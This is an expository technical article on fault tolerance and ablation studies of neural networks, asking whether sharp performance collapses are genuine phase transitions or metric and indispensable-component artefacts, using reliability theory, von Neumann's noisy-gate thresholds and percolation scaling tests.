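# Phase transitions and metric artefacts in fault-tolerance and ablation studies of neural networks

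## Faults, ablations and what is measured

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working correctly when some of its components are defective. Engineers have studied it in computers for decades, and researchers now study it in neural networks, the trained statistical models behind image classifiers and chatbots. They corrupt or remove parts of a network, measure how well the rest performs, and repeat with more damage. In several of these experiments, performance holds steady at first and then falls abruptly. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, for example, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) silenced three neurons in a language model with 72 billion parameters, and its main error measure rose more than two-thousandfold. They call such collapses phase transitions.

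The term "phase transition" comes from physics, where it means a singular change in the collective behaviour of a very large system, such as the freezing of water. A sharp fall on a graph may come from a change of this kind. It may instead occur because the removed parts happened to include a few that the network depends on, or because the scoring makes a slow decline look sudden.

### Fault, error and failure

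*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions in reliability engineering. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. When a stray particle flips a bit in a computer's memory, the flipped bit is a fault, the wrong number a calculation then uses is an error, and the wrong answer on the screen is a failure.

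A fault stays dormant until it causes an error, and Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the output. A flipped bit has no effect if the program overwrites it before reading it. One fault can also produce several errors, as Amel Solouki, Angizi and Violante (2024) point out in *Dependability in Embedded Systems*. They distinguish transient faults, which soon disappear, from intermittent faults, which come and go, and permanent faults, which last until somebody repairs or replaces the component. A bit flip during one calculation is transient, while a neuron that an experimenter switches off for a whole test behaves like a permanent fault.

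A system can also fail partially, losing some functions but continuing in a degraded mode. Researchers studying language models therefore have to decide how large a change in the output counts as a failure. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any change in the output text, down to a single token (the word or word fragment that a model processes as one unit). *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) counts wrong final answers on benchmark questions. A flipped bit that changes the wording but leaves the final answer correct could therefore count as a failure in the first study but not in the second.

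### How a fault-injection campaign runs

Researchers inject hardware faults on purpose because real ones are too rare to wait for. In *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk calculate that the probability of a single bit flip is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that runs for one second and uses one mebibyte of memory.

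They first run the program without any fault and record what it does. This golden run serves as the reference. They then pick a moment and a memory bit at random, restart the program, pause it at that moment, flip the bit and let the program continue. They compare the outcome with the golden run, sort it into a category and repeat the procedure many times. If F out of N injections end in failure, F/N estimates the probability that a fault of this kind causes a failure. They have to sample because trying every bit at every moment of that one-second program would take about 266 million years of processor time. They also choose the categories. Schirmeier and colleagues originally distinguished eight outcomes, then merged them into "No Effect" and "Failure".

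The same procedure works for neural networks with some adjustments. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes a golden run for each input image and three results of a fault: no difference, different output values but the same predicted class, or a different predicted class. Chai and colleagues use the categories masked (no effect), silent data corruption (wrong output without any warning) and crash. Language models tend to choose their words partly at random, which would make a golden run useless as a reference. Huang and colleagues removed the randomness by always taking the highest-scoring token, so that they could attribute a changed answer to the fault. They flipped one bit per trial, either in a stored weight or in an intermediate result, and compared accuracy with and without faults on three models and thirteen tasks. On one set of multiple-choice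 reasoning questions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.20% without faults and 81.76% when the flip occurred during the computation of the first answer token.

Studies normally inject one fault per run because two independent faults are very unlikely in a short run. This gives a single failure rate but doesn't show what happens as damage accumulates. Chai and colleagues injected between one and eight faults per run, with 4,000 runs on each of six models. The average share of abnormal runs rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight, which they describe as a sharp rise. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of making a run abnormal, eight faults would make 1 − 0.783⁸ of the runs abnormal, or about 86%. This calculation is rough because it treats six different models as one, but it shows that failures can increase steeply without the faults interacting.

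### Neurons, weights, layers and the running sum

Ablation means removing or overwriting units of a trained network in order to see what changes. What counts as a unit varies between studies.

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. The result is its activation. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. A layer is a large block of these calculations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between the tokens of a text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

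Transformer layers do not simply replace one another's output. Each token has a long list of numbers attached to it, and every layer reads that list and adds its own contribution. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, write the step as

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + f(xₖ, θₖ)

where xₖ is the list as it enters layer k, θₖ stands for the weights of that layer, and f is the layer's calculation. After the last layer the list equals the original input plus the sum of all the contributions. The Bau Lab, in its course notes on neural networks, credits Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, with introducing the idea of this running sum under the name "residual stream".

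Masking and pruning change different parts of the equation. Masking a neuron means overwriting its activation, which changes one number inside f. Zero ablation, which Qin and colleagues use, overwrites the activation with zero, while mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over many inputs. Pruning a weight means setting it to zero, which alters θₖ and cuts one connection. Pruning usually removes a large fraction of the weights at once.

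To drop a layer is more drastic. With layer k − 1 gone, layer k has to work on the list that the missing layer would have received:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ₋₁ + f(xₖ₋₁, θₖ)

Removing a layer deletes one term from the sum of layer outputs, so the next layer computes its own term from an input it did not receive in training, and the disturbance passes to every later layer. Gromov and colleagues reasoned that the harm should be small where the list of numbers passed between layers changes little from one layer to the next, and they chose which layers to drop by measuring that change. They also tested "healing", a short round of further training after the layers are removed. A curve for healed models reflects both the damage and the repair, so it is not directly comparable with a curve for models that were not retrained.

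### Loss, perplexity, accuracy and chance

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(correct token), and perplexity = exp(loss)

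where the sum runs over all T tokens. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, its loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats, and its perplexity is 2. It does as well as somebody choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. If damage cuts the probability to 0.005, the loss rises to 5.30 nats and the perplexity to 200. Both figures describe the same change. Each additional nat of loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.72, whatever the starting point.

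Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It does not measure the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

Each of these scores has a chance level, the score that guessing would give. On questions with four options it is 25% accuracy. For loss it is ln V, where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3.2 models have 128,256 tokens, so uniform guessing would give them a loss of about 11.8 nats and a perplexity of 128,256. A model can do worse than chance. If it puts nearly all its probability on wrong tokens, its loss is higher than that of uniform guessing. Accuracy can also fall below chance when the model has to write out its answer. On one benchmark, Qin and colleagues accepted only answers in a prescribed wording, so a model that produces gibberish scores zero.

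Experiments also detect less damage when a model's accuracy is already near chance. Huang and colleagues found that faults had little measurable effect on a multilingual task where their models were already close to guessing. The models had little accuracy left to lose, so this result does not show that they were resilient.

### The degradation curve

A degradation curve plots a performance score on the vertical axis against the amount of damage on the horizontal axis. The amount of damage is the control variable, the quantity the experimenter changes, such as the number of neurons masked, the fraction of layers dropped or the number of bits flipped. As damage increases, accuracy falls while loss and perplexity rise, so worse performance can appear as a rising line.

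The curve also depends on the order in which neurons are removed, so it is not a property of the network alone. When Qin and colleagues masked neurons at random in three models of about 70 billion parameters, perplexity rose gradually, but it rose sharply after only a few when they masked the neurons their search had ranked highest.

Degradation curves come in roughly three shapes. In a gradual decline, each further unit of damage lowers the score by about as much as the one before. In a steep but smooth fall, most of the loss happens within a narrow range of damage, but the score still passes through intermediate values, and smaller steps would reveal more of them. In a jump, the score goes from one level to another with no intermediate values, however small the steps. A steep fall and a jump can look identical on a graph, particularly when the steps are large. The models that Gromov and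 colleagues pruned have between 32 and 80 layers, and this kind of experiment removes only whole layers, so the smallest step is 1% to 3% of the network.

Their results also show how much the shape of the curve depends on the score. For the Llama 2 models, accuracy on four-option exam questions stayed roughly flat until 45% to 55% of the layers were removed, then fell sharply to the 25% expected from random guessing. After healing, the same models' loss rose slowly and steadily through the region where accuracy collapsed. Without healing, the loss also rose fairly sharply at about the same fraction of layers, so the breakdown of the unhealed networks was not just an artefact of the accuracy score.

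A similar mismatch appears in models that describe images. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that masking neurons in one such model cut a score for the match between text and image from 30 to 20. In this case perplexity rose only modestly, even though the model's descriptions had already degenerated.

A curve may fall sharply because of the collective behaviour of the network, the loss of a few indispensable parts, or the measurement. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) links the collapse to an internal transition in how a model with dropped layers arrives at its decision. However, the evidence comes mainly from multiple-choice tasks, where the outcome is already discrete, and it is an open question whether the same would hold for free text.

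The cause of a sharp collapse affects how an operator should respond to it. Suppose a network seems unharmed with 30% of its units gone and collapses at 35%. If the collapse is collective, the operator can treat the distance to the threshold as a safety margin, at least for random damage, and can widen it by adding redundancy. If the network depends on a few parts, the operator can't rely much on the 30% figure, because much less damage would have the same effect if it hit those parts. It then makes sense to protect those parts in particular. Huang and colleagues propose targeted measures of this kind, such as error-checking only the more vulnerable kinds of layer, or computing the first output token twice and comparing the copies. If the sharpness comes from the measurement, the network may have been getting worse since the first few per cent of units were removed. In that case there was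 no safety margin, and the operator should replace the score first.

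## How redundancy produces a real threshold

A system is redundant if it has more components than its task needs. With enough redundancy of the right kind, a small rise in the components' failure rate can take the system from nearly always working to nearly always failing. This threshold is a property of the system, whatever score an experimenter uses. Not every large system has such a threshold; it depends on how the system relies on its components.

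### Series, parallel and k-out-of-n systems

*The Reliability of K Out of N Systems* (Boland and Proschan, 1983) defines a k-out-of-n system as a system of n independent components that works if and only if at least k of them work. A series system needs all of its components to work, so k = n, while a parallel system needs only one, so k = 1. A majority vote among an odd number n of components has k = (n + 1)/2.

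Suppose each component fails with probability p, independently of the others. Then

P(system works) = Σ C(n, i) × (1 − p)ⁱ × pⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs from i = k to i = n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i components out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly i components work. With three components and p = 0.1, a series system works 72.9% of the time, a two-out-of-three system 97.2% and a parallel system 99.9%.

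### Two large systems, one sharp threshold

In a majority vote among n components, the average number of failures is np. The number varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), or about √n/2 when p is near one half. As a fraction of n, this standard deviation is about 1/(2√n), so it shrinks as n grows.

The system survives if fewer than half of its components fail. For large n, the failed fraction roughly follows a normal distribution, so the probability of survival is 90% when the mean fraction is 1.28 standard deviations below one half, and 10% when it is 1.28 standard deviations above. Survival therefore falls from 90% to 10% over a range of p about 1.28/√n wide, which is 0.13 for n = 101 and 0.013 for n = 10,001.

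At a failure rate of p = 0.45, a single component works 55% of the time. A system that needs a majority of its components works 57% of the time with three components, about 84% with 101, and practically always with 10,001. At p = 0.55 the effect reverses, and the system of 10,001 practically never works.

Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, shows that the slope of the failure curve at its midpoint grows like the square root of the number of voters. The formula gives a slope of 1.5 for three voters, about 8 for 101 and about 80 for 10,001. If a system needs k of its n components, the threshold is at p = 1 − k/n. A large system that needs 70% of its components therefore fails at around p = 0.3, and its band also narrows like 1/√n.

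Now consider a system with K indispensable parts. It may have any number of other parts, but it fails if even one of the K fails. If each fails with probability q, the system survives with probability

(1 − q)ᴷ ≈ exp(−qK)

as long as q is small. This is a series system of K parts. The rough estimate given earlier for eight bit flips, 1 − 0.783⁸, has the same form.

Survival is 90% at q = 0.105/K and 10% at q = 2.303/K. The second value of q is about 22 times the first for any K. The table compares the two systems.

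| System | Failure probability at 90% survival | Failure probability at 10% survival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 | 0.196 | 0.804 | 4.1 |
| Majority of 101 | 0.437 | 0.563 | 1.29 |
| Majority of 10,001 | 0.4936 | 0.5064 | 1.03 |
| 100 indispensable parts | 0.00105 | 0.0228 | 22 |
| 10,000 indispensable parts | 0.0000105 | 0.00023 | 22 |

On a graph, the indispensable parts can easily appear to have a threshold. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the curve for 10,000 parts looks like a vertical drop next to zero, and its band is narrower than that of the 10,001 voters. But the whole curve has moved towards zero by the same factor as the band has shrunk. On a logarithmic axis, it slides to the left as K grows and keeps the same shape. If a larger network has no more indispensable parts than a smaller one, the curve doesn't even move. A steep drop at one size is therefore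 weak evidence of a threshold. Comparing curves across sizes, which physicists call finite-size scaling, is much more informative.

The table assumes that each component fails at random, so the number of failures varies between runs. Many ablation experiments instead remove a fixed number of units. A k-out-of-n system then survives n − k removals and fails at the next one, even if it has only three components. With indispensable parts, the curve stays smooth because removing a random fraction q of all units still removes each indispensable part with probability q. Removing a fixed number of units can therefore produce a perfectly sharp drop in a small voting system that has no large-scale collective behaviour.

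Components in real systems also differ in how often they fail. In voting systems, these differences make the fall in reliability at the threshold slightly steeper. Boland and Proschan prove that, for a given average reliability, differences between components make a k-out-of-n system more reliable when every component's reliability is above (k − 1)/(n − 1), and less reliable when every component's is below it. For a majority vote, this level is one half. The proof assumes that every component has an equal vote, which may not be true of the neurons in a trained network.

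### The S-shaped curve

Edward Moore and Claude Shannon studied a more general version of the problem in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (1956). Relays are the electrically operated switches in telephone exchanges and early computers. Moore and Shannon showed that a designer with enough relays can build an arbitrarily reliable circuit, however unreliable the individual relays are.

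A reliability function plots system reliability against component reliability. On the diagonal of this graph, the system is as reliable as one of its components. *Generalized S-Shapedness of Reliability Functions* states that if a reliability function crosses the diagonal, it does so in an S shape. The system is less reliable than a single component below the crossing and more reliable above it.

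A designer can use the crossing to decide when redundancy is worth having. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) analyses two-out-of-three voting, for which the reliability function is 3R² − 2R³ and the crossing is at R = 0.5. Its example is a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure, which gives it a 37% chance of finishing. Triplicating the whole computer and voting at the end lowers that chance to 31%, because 37% is below the crossing. Splitting the computer into 60 equally reliable modules makes each one about 98% reliable, well above the crossing. Triplicating each module separately, with perfect voting circuits in between, then raises the computer's chance of finishing to 95%.

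The S shape also means that nesting systems makes the curve steeper. A designer can replace each component of a two-out-of-three system with another two-out-of-three system, and repeat this many times. Each round brings the system closer to perfect reliability if component reliability starts above the crossing, and closer to certain failure if it starts below. In the limit of infinite nesting, the curve becomes a step at the crossing.

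A single S-shaped curve need not be sharp, though. The majority of three has an S-shaped curve, but its fall from 90% to 10% covers 61% of the range of p. Moore and Shannon's result doesn't establish how the curve changes as a system grows, and it doesn't apply to a system whose curve never crosses the diagonal. Series systems of two or more components never cross it, because they are always less reliable than a single component.

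*Crossing properties of reliability functions* (1992) proves that the reliability curve of a k-out-of-n system crosses that of any coherent system at most once. A system is coherent if every component matters and repairing one never does harm. Where the two curves cross, the k-out-of-n curve is steeper. With independent failures, voting is therefore about as abrupt as a system of n components can be.

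### When the voters fail too

The results so far assume that the device that counts the votes never fails. Lyons and Vanderkulk also considered voting circuits that can fail. If these circuits work 99.9% of the time, their example computer has at most a 98.8% chance of finishing, which it reaches with 1,000 modules. Beyond that number, failures of the extra voting circuits outweigh the benefit of smaller modules, and the chance of finishing falls toward zero as the number of modules grows.

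If the components that take a vote are themselves unreliable, the designer needs several votes, then a vote on those votes, and so on. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compares this problem to the old question of who will watch the watchman. John von Neumann took it up in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, published as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952).

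His components are gates, which compute one binary output from a few binary inputs. Each gate gives the opposite of the correct output with probability ε, independently of all the others. Suppose three copies of a calculation, each wrong with probability η, feed into a majority gate. Two or three of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The gate's output is wrong if most of its inputs are wrong and the gate works, or if most of its inputs are right and the gate fails. Adding these two cases gives

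η' = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

where η' is the error probability after the vote. Three such outputs can feed another majority gate, and the designer can continue in this way for as many layers as the calculation needs. The error can stay low only if it settles at some level where η' = η.

One solution is always η = 1/2, at which the output is no better than a coin toss. Sun finds the others by dividing out this solution, which leaves a quadratic equation:

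(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0

Its smaller root is

η = ½ × [1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))]

For ε = 0.01 the error settles at 0.0103, barely above the error of a single gate. For ε = 0.10 it settles at 0.146, for ε = 0.15 at 0.311 and for ε = 0.16 at 0.379. At ε = 1/6 the square root is zero, and the low-error solution merges with 1/2. Above 1/6 the quadratic has no real solution, so the only remaining solution is 1/2, which makes the output no better than a coin toss.

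The same starting error, η = 0.30, can thus fall or rise depending on ε. With ε = 0.10, the first two votes reduce the error to 0.273 and then 0.246, and it continues to fall towards 0.146. With ε = 0.20, the first two votes raise it to 0.330 and then 0.353, and it continues to rise towards 0.5.

The threshold is exact only for an unlimited number of layers. If the inputs start without errors, ten layers of voting leave an error of 0.28 for ε = 0.15 and 0.37 for ε = 0.18. After a hundred layers, the errors are 0.31 and 0.50. The gap between the two sides of 1/6 grows with depth, as expected of a real threshold. The settled error climbs more and more steeply as ε rises to 1/6, but it reaches 1/2 without a jump, so a real threshold doesn't require a discontinuous curve.

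### What Hajek and Weller proved

The recursion shows that three-way majority voting fails at ε = 1/6. Another arrangement of three-input gates might still have worked above that value. Von Neumann suspected that none would, but his reliable construction needed ε below 0.0073.

In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, Hajek and Weller (1991) proved that formulas of noisy three-input gates can reliably compute every Boolean function (a function with binary inputs and a binary output) if ε is below 1/6, and cannot if ε is 1/6 or more. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate.

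To prove the impossibility half, they considered the simpler task of preserving a single bit through many layers. They showed that when ε is at least 1/6, no three-input gate does this better than a majority gate, and the recursion already shows that majority gates lose the bit. Since L − 1 layers of three-input gates can take at most 3ᴸ⁻¹ inputs, a function of more variables must have at least one whose value passes through at least L gates. The error therefore approaches 1/2 as the number of variables grows.

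To show that reliable computation is possible, they replaced each step of an ordinary calculation with many independent copies and sent the copies through layers of majority gates. Voting brings the error close to the low-error solution. The next step raises the error again, but not so far that further voting can't bring it back down.

"Reliable" here means only that the output's error probability stays below some fixed value under 1/2, however large the function. The output can never be perfect because the last gate can always fail, as Evans and Schulman (2003) point out in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*. They also extended the proof to gates with any odd number of inputs k. The noise limit rises from 1/6 for three inputs to 7/30 for five, and it approaches 1/2 as k grows.

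Hajek and Weller's result also requires the gates to fail independently, each with a probability of exactly ε, which they call "reliably unreliable". If some gates may fail with a probability below ε, the known methods work only up to 0.08415, and the true limit lies between that figure and 1/6. The impossibility proof doesn't cover circuits in which one gate can feed several others. For those circuits, earlier work by Evans and Schulman rules out reliable computation only from about 0.21 upwards.

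Working below the threshold can also require many more components. Shannon describes a second scheme of von Neumann's, which carries each bit on a bundle of lines and reads it from whether nearly all or very few of them carry a 1. Von Neumann estimated that a machine built this way from majority gates that fail once in 200 operations can reach an error probability of 10⁻²⁰, but needs 60,000 times as many components. The threshold result shows that reliability is possible in principle, but a given machine just below the threshold may still be unreliable.

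### A threshold for noisy neurons

Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, extended this line of work from gates to artificial neurons. In their noise model, a connection between neurons fails with probability p and delivers a zero, and each neuron's output carries a random error with standard deviation σ.

They began with failed connections alone. Their faulty neuron is a rectified linear unit, which passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero, but it also outputs zero with probability p whatever its input. In a single run, this amounts to zero ablation of randomly chosen neurons. They replaced each neuron with a small circuit that takes the median of several copies' outputs, using faulty neurons to calculate the median too. They then nested this construction inside itself several times. Each further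 level of nesting reduces the error if p is below a threshold, which converged to about 3.72% in simulations.

Random errors in the output values are harder to correct. Averaging N copies reduces their standard deviation only from σ to σ/√N, whereas repetition suppresses outright failures exponentially. Zlokapa and colleagues therefore borrowed a scheme from grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that help to represent an animal's location. A grid code stores a number as its position within several repeating cycles of different lengths. Each position alone fits many numbers, but together they fit only the correct one, so the network can recover it even if each position is slightly off. Their network repeatedly decodes the number, applies the next operation and encodes the result again, using noisy neurons at every stage.

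They used this code to build a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both of its inputs are 1. Every Boolean function can be built from such gates. They then placed the gates inside an error-correcting design by William Evans and Nicholas Pippenger, which works if and only if each NAND gate fails with a probability below (3 − √7)/4, or about 0.09. The threshold for neurons follows from this figure. Any combination of p and σ that keeps the neural NAND gate's failure rate below 0.09 allows calculations of any length with an arbitrarily small error. (The final answer is spread over many neurons, so it doesn't depend on a single last gate.)

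In a modest numerical check, they simulated a network that multiplies two two-bit numbers, which takes six AND gates and two XOR gates. The neurons' outputs had random errors, but no connections failed. As their formula predicted, the number of neurons needed grew exponentially with σ², but only logarithmically as the target error rate fell. They also mapped the threshold for a single NAND gate by simulation, and it agreed with their analytical estimate.

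Zlokapa and colleagues call the result a phase transition. The term is reasonable for their construction because the threshold holds for calculations of unlimited size. They also state that the threshold is only a lower bound. Their design stops working above it, but a better design might still work there.

The network in the study is designed as a code, with weights and a layout chosen so that errors cancel and explicit stages for correcting them. Ordinary language models are not designed this way, and nobody has shown that training produces an equivalent. The 3.72% and 0.09 figures therefore do not predict how many neurons a trained network can lose. The study shows that a neural network can have a real fault-tolerance threshold, but whether any particular trained network has one remains open.

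### Failures with a common cause

All of these thresholds depend on components failing independently. In practice, components often share a power supply, a clock or a design flaw. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered one such case, a single timing generator that drives many triplicated modules. Their formula multiplies the modules' combined reliability by the generator's, so the computer cannot be more reliable than the generator, however good the voting is.

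No amount of redundancy can reduce the failure rate more than tenfold if a tenth of each component's failures come from a shared event that disables all components together. Suppose each component fails about 1% of the time. If all failures were independent, two-out-of-three voting would reduce the failure rate to 0.03%, a 34-fold improvement. With the shared event, the system fails about 0.12% of the time, which is only about an eightfold improvement. With 101 voters, independent failures almost never bring the system down, but the shared event still does so 0.1% of the time.

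A shared event of this kind lowers the top of the survival curve but leaves the fall around p = 0.5 as sharp as before. Shared conditions can flatten the fall itself. Suppose the failure probability is the same for all components in any one run, but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, perhaps because some runs are hotter than others. For a majority vote, the fall from 90% to 10% now covers a band of roughly

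2.56 × √(0.05² + 1/(4n))

The term 1/(4n) comes from independent failures and shrinks as the system grows, while the 0.05² term comes from the shared variation and stays constant. With 101 voters the band is 0.18 wide, compared with 0.13 without the shared variation. With 10,001 voters it is 0.13 wide, ten times what it would be if failures were independent, and adding more voters hardly narrows it.

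The correlation between any two components in this example is only 0.01 (0.05² divided by 0.25, the variance of a single component at p = 0.5). Pairwise tests could easily miss it, yet it makes an unlimited number of voters behave like about 100 independent ones. If a curve stops sharpening as the system grows, the system may therefore lack redundancy, or it may be redundant but have slightly correlated failures.

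Common causes are hard to avoid in neural networks. All the neurons in a transformer layer work from the same running list of numbers, so a large enough disturbance to that list affects all of them. Repeating a calculation helps only against faults that the copies do not share. For example, Huang and colleagues propose computing the first output token twice and comparing the results, which can reveal a bit flip during one of the calculations. If the flipped bit is in a stored weight, however, the comparison can't reveal it, because both calculations use the same wrong weight and produce the same wrong token.

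## What separates a phase transition from a steep curve

Physicists distinguish a phase transition from a steep curve by comparing systems of different sizes. The same comparison distinguishes systems that work by majority vote from systems in which every part is indispensable.

### Singularities and order parameters

*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) defines a phase transition as a point of singularity. A quantity has a singularity where it jumps, or where its slope or some higher derivative jumps or becomes infinite. The experimenter reaches this point by changing a control variable, such as temperature. The order parameter is the quantity whose value differs between the two phases. For boiling water it is density, and for a magnet it is magnetisation, the degree to which the atoms' magnetic directions line up.

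A magnet can show a first-order transition, a continuous transition and a crossover. At low temperature, its magnetisation points along the surrounding magnetic field. If the experimenter slowly reverses the field, the magnetisation jumps from one direction to the other as the field passes through zero, which is a first-order transition. If the experimenter instead heats the magnet without any field, the magnetisation shrinks continuously to zero at a critical temperature. Its curve has a singularity there, so this is a continuous phase transition. Above the critical temperature, reversing the field changes the magnetisation smoothly, even in an infinitely large magnet. This change is a crossover rather than a phase transition, although it can be very steep just above the critical temperature.

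Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. The equilibrium properties of a magnet follow from the logarithm of a sum with one exponential term for each possible arrangement of its atoms. A finite sum of these terms is smooth, and so is its logarithm, so the singularity that defines a phase transition requires an infinite sum. Physicists still disagreed in 1937 about whether such a sum could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman of a meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals put the question to a vote.

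A similar argument applies to ablation. Suppose an experimenter removes each of N units with probability q, and Qₙ is the average score with exactly n units gone. The average score is then

Q(q) = Σ C(N, n) × qⁿ × (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁿ × Qₙ

where the sum runs from n = 0 to n = N. Newman and Ziff, in *A fast Monte Carlo algorithm for site or bond percolation*, use the same formula for physical networks. It is a polynomial in q, so it has no singularity, whatever the network computes. The individual values Qₙ can differ greatly from one n to the next, but that also happens in a three-component voting system.

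Real materials are also finite, and *Theories of Matter* (2010) notes that natural phase transitions look very sharp but are slightly rounded. A kettle of water holds so many molecules that the rounding is too small to see. A neural network has far fewer units, and an experimenter looking at one rounded curve can't tell whether it would sharpen towards a singularity in larger networks. Claiming that a network has a phase transition therefore means claiming that the curves for a family of networks approach a singularity as the networks grow.

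### Percolation

Percolation is the standard example of a phase transition in a damaged network. The model starts with a square grid of L × L points, with a link between every pair of neighbours. Each link is removed with probability q, and the remaining links join the points into clusters. The order parameter S is the fraction of points in the largest cluster as L goes to infinity.

For this grid the threshold is exactly one half, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Percolation on complex networks*, explain. If fewer than half of the links are missing, one cluster spans the whole grid and holds a fixed share of its points. If more than half are missing, only finite clusters remain and S is zero. Just below the threshold,

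S ∝ (½ − q)^β

with β = 5/36 in two dimensions, an exact value that *Some Exact Results on Bond Percolation* (2012) lists with several others. Numbers such as β are called critical exponents. Because β is small, the distance to the threshold has to shrink 147-fold before S falls by half. On an ordinary graph this looks like a jump. The transition is nevertheless continuous, because S passes through every intermediate value on its way to zero.

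On a finite grid the singularity is rounded, and the theory predicts by how much. The correlation length ξ, roughly the diameter of the largest typical clusters, grows as |q − ½|^(−ν) near the threshold, with ν = 4/3. Once ξ exceeds L, the grid is too small for the two phases to be distinguishable. According to Newman and Ziff, the width of this critical region shrinks as L^(−1/ν). The table gives the predictions for three grids, relative to the smallest one. The last column excludes the largest cluster and averages over points, which gives bigger clusters more weight.

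| Points per side | Width of the critical region | Share of points in the largest cluster, at the threshold | Mean size of the other clusters, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 62 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.62 | 3,800 |

### Narrowing and crossing

The simplest test for a phase transition is whether the range of damage over which a system goes from mostly working to mostly failing narrows towards zero as the system grows. The threshold must also settle at a level of damage above zero. A system fails the test if the range stops narrowing at some width, or if the threshold falls towards zero as fast as the range narrows, as it does when the parts are indispensable. Narrowing can't show whether a transition is first-order or continuous, because the range shrinks in both cases.

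Some quantities have the same value at the threshold for every system size, so the curves for different sizes all cross at one point. For a majority vote among an odd number of components, the survival probability is one half at p = 0.5. In percolation, physicists often use the probability that a cluster wraps around a grid whose opposite edges are joined.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Critical behaviors and universality classes of percolation phase transitions*, divided the size of the second-largest cluster by that of the largest in grids with missing points rather than missing links. The curves of this ratio for three grid sizes crossed where 59.276% of the points were present, which agrees with earlier estimates of the threshold.

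Two curves of different steepness will usually cross somewhere, so the test needs at least three sizes. It fails if the crossing points keep drifting as larger systems are added. Many scores don't take the same value at the threshold in systems of every size. The share of points in the largest cluster, for instance, falls with size at the threshold, as the table shows. There is no general reason to expect a language model's accuracy or loss to be the same at the threshold in models of every size, so a missing crossing in those scores is only weak evidence against a phase transition.

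### Finite-size scaling

A more demanding test uses the whole curve. For a continuous transition, finite-size scaling theory predicts that the largest cluster's share s depends on damage and size as

s(q, L) = L^(−β/ν) × f((q − q_c) × L^(1/ν))

where q_c is the threshold and f is a single function for all sizes. To test this, a researcher plots s × L^(β/ν) against (q − q_c) × L^(1/ν). If the formula holds, the curves for different sizes fall on top of one another near the threshold. Physicists call this a data collapse, which has nothing to do with the collapse of a network.

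Zhu and colleagues simulated grids from 32 to 8,192 points per side, with 12.8 million runs for each size. They estimated β/ν at 0.108 ± 0.004; the exact value is 5/48, or about 0.104. Their cluster-ratio curves also collapsed onto a single curve when they set 1/ν to its exact value of 0.75.

The test fails if no single set of exponents brings the curves together, or if the best exponents keep changing when the researcher leaves out the smallest systems. *Continuous Percolation Phase Transitions of Two-dimensional Lattice Networks* (2012) states that the curves collapse only with the correct exponent. But with little or noisy data, a wrong exponent can look acceptable. The formula has three adjustable numbers, q_c, β/ν and 1/ν, and any two S-shaped curves can be shifted and stretched until they roughly overlap. A collapse of two or three sizes that differ by a factor of two or three is therefore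 weak evidence. A collapse is much more convincing if a theory fixes the exponents in advance, or if exponents fitted to small systems correctly predict the curve of a larger one.

### Fluctuations, two-peaked outcomes and hysteresis

Repeated runs at the same level of damage give different results. If a score averages the contributions of N nearly independent units, its variance between runs shrinks like 1/N, so N times the variance stays constant. Near a phase transition, distant parts of the system vary together, and N times the variance has a peak that grows with N. If the peak stays the same height as N increases, the system fails this test for a phase transition.

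If N times the variance of a network's score grows with network size N, that alone does not prove a phase transition, because indispensable parts can have the same effect. If a network works perfectly or not at all depending on whether one particular neuron survives, its score has a variance of up to 0.25 at any network size. N times the variance then grows with N even without any collective effect. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by the width of the variance peak. As the network grows, the peak narrows around the threshold at a phase transition but stays broad if a single neuron is responsible.

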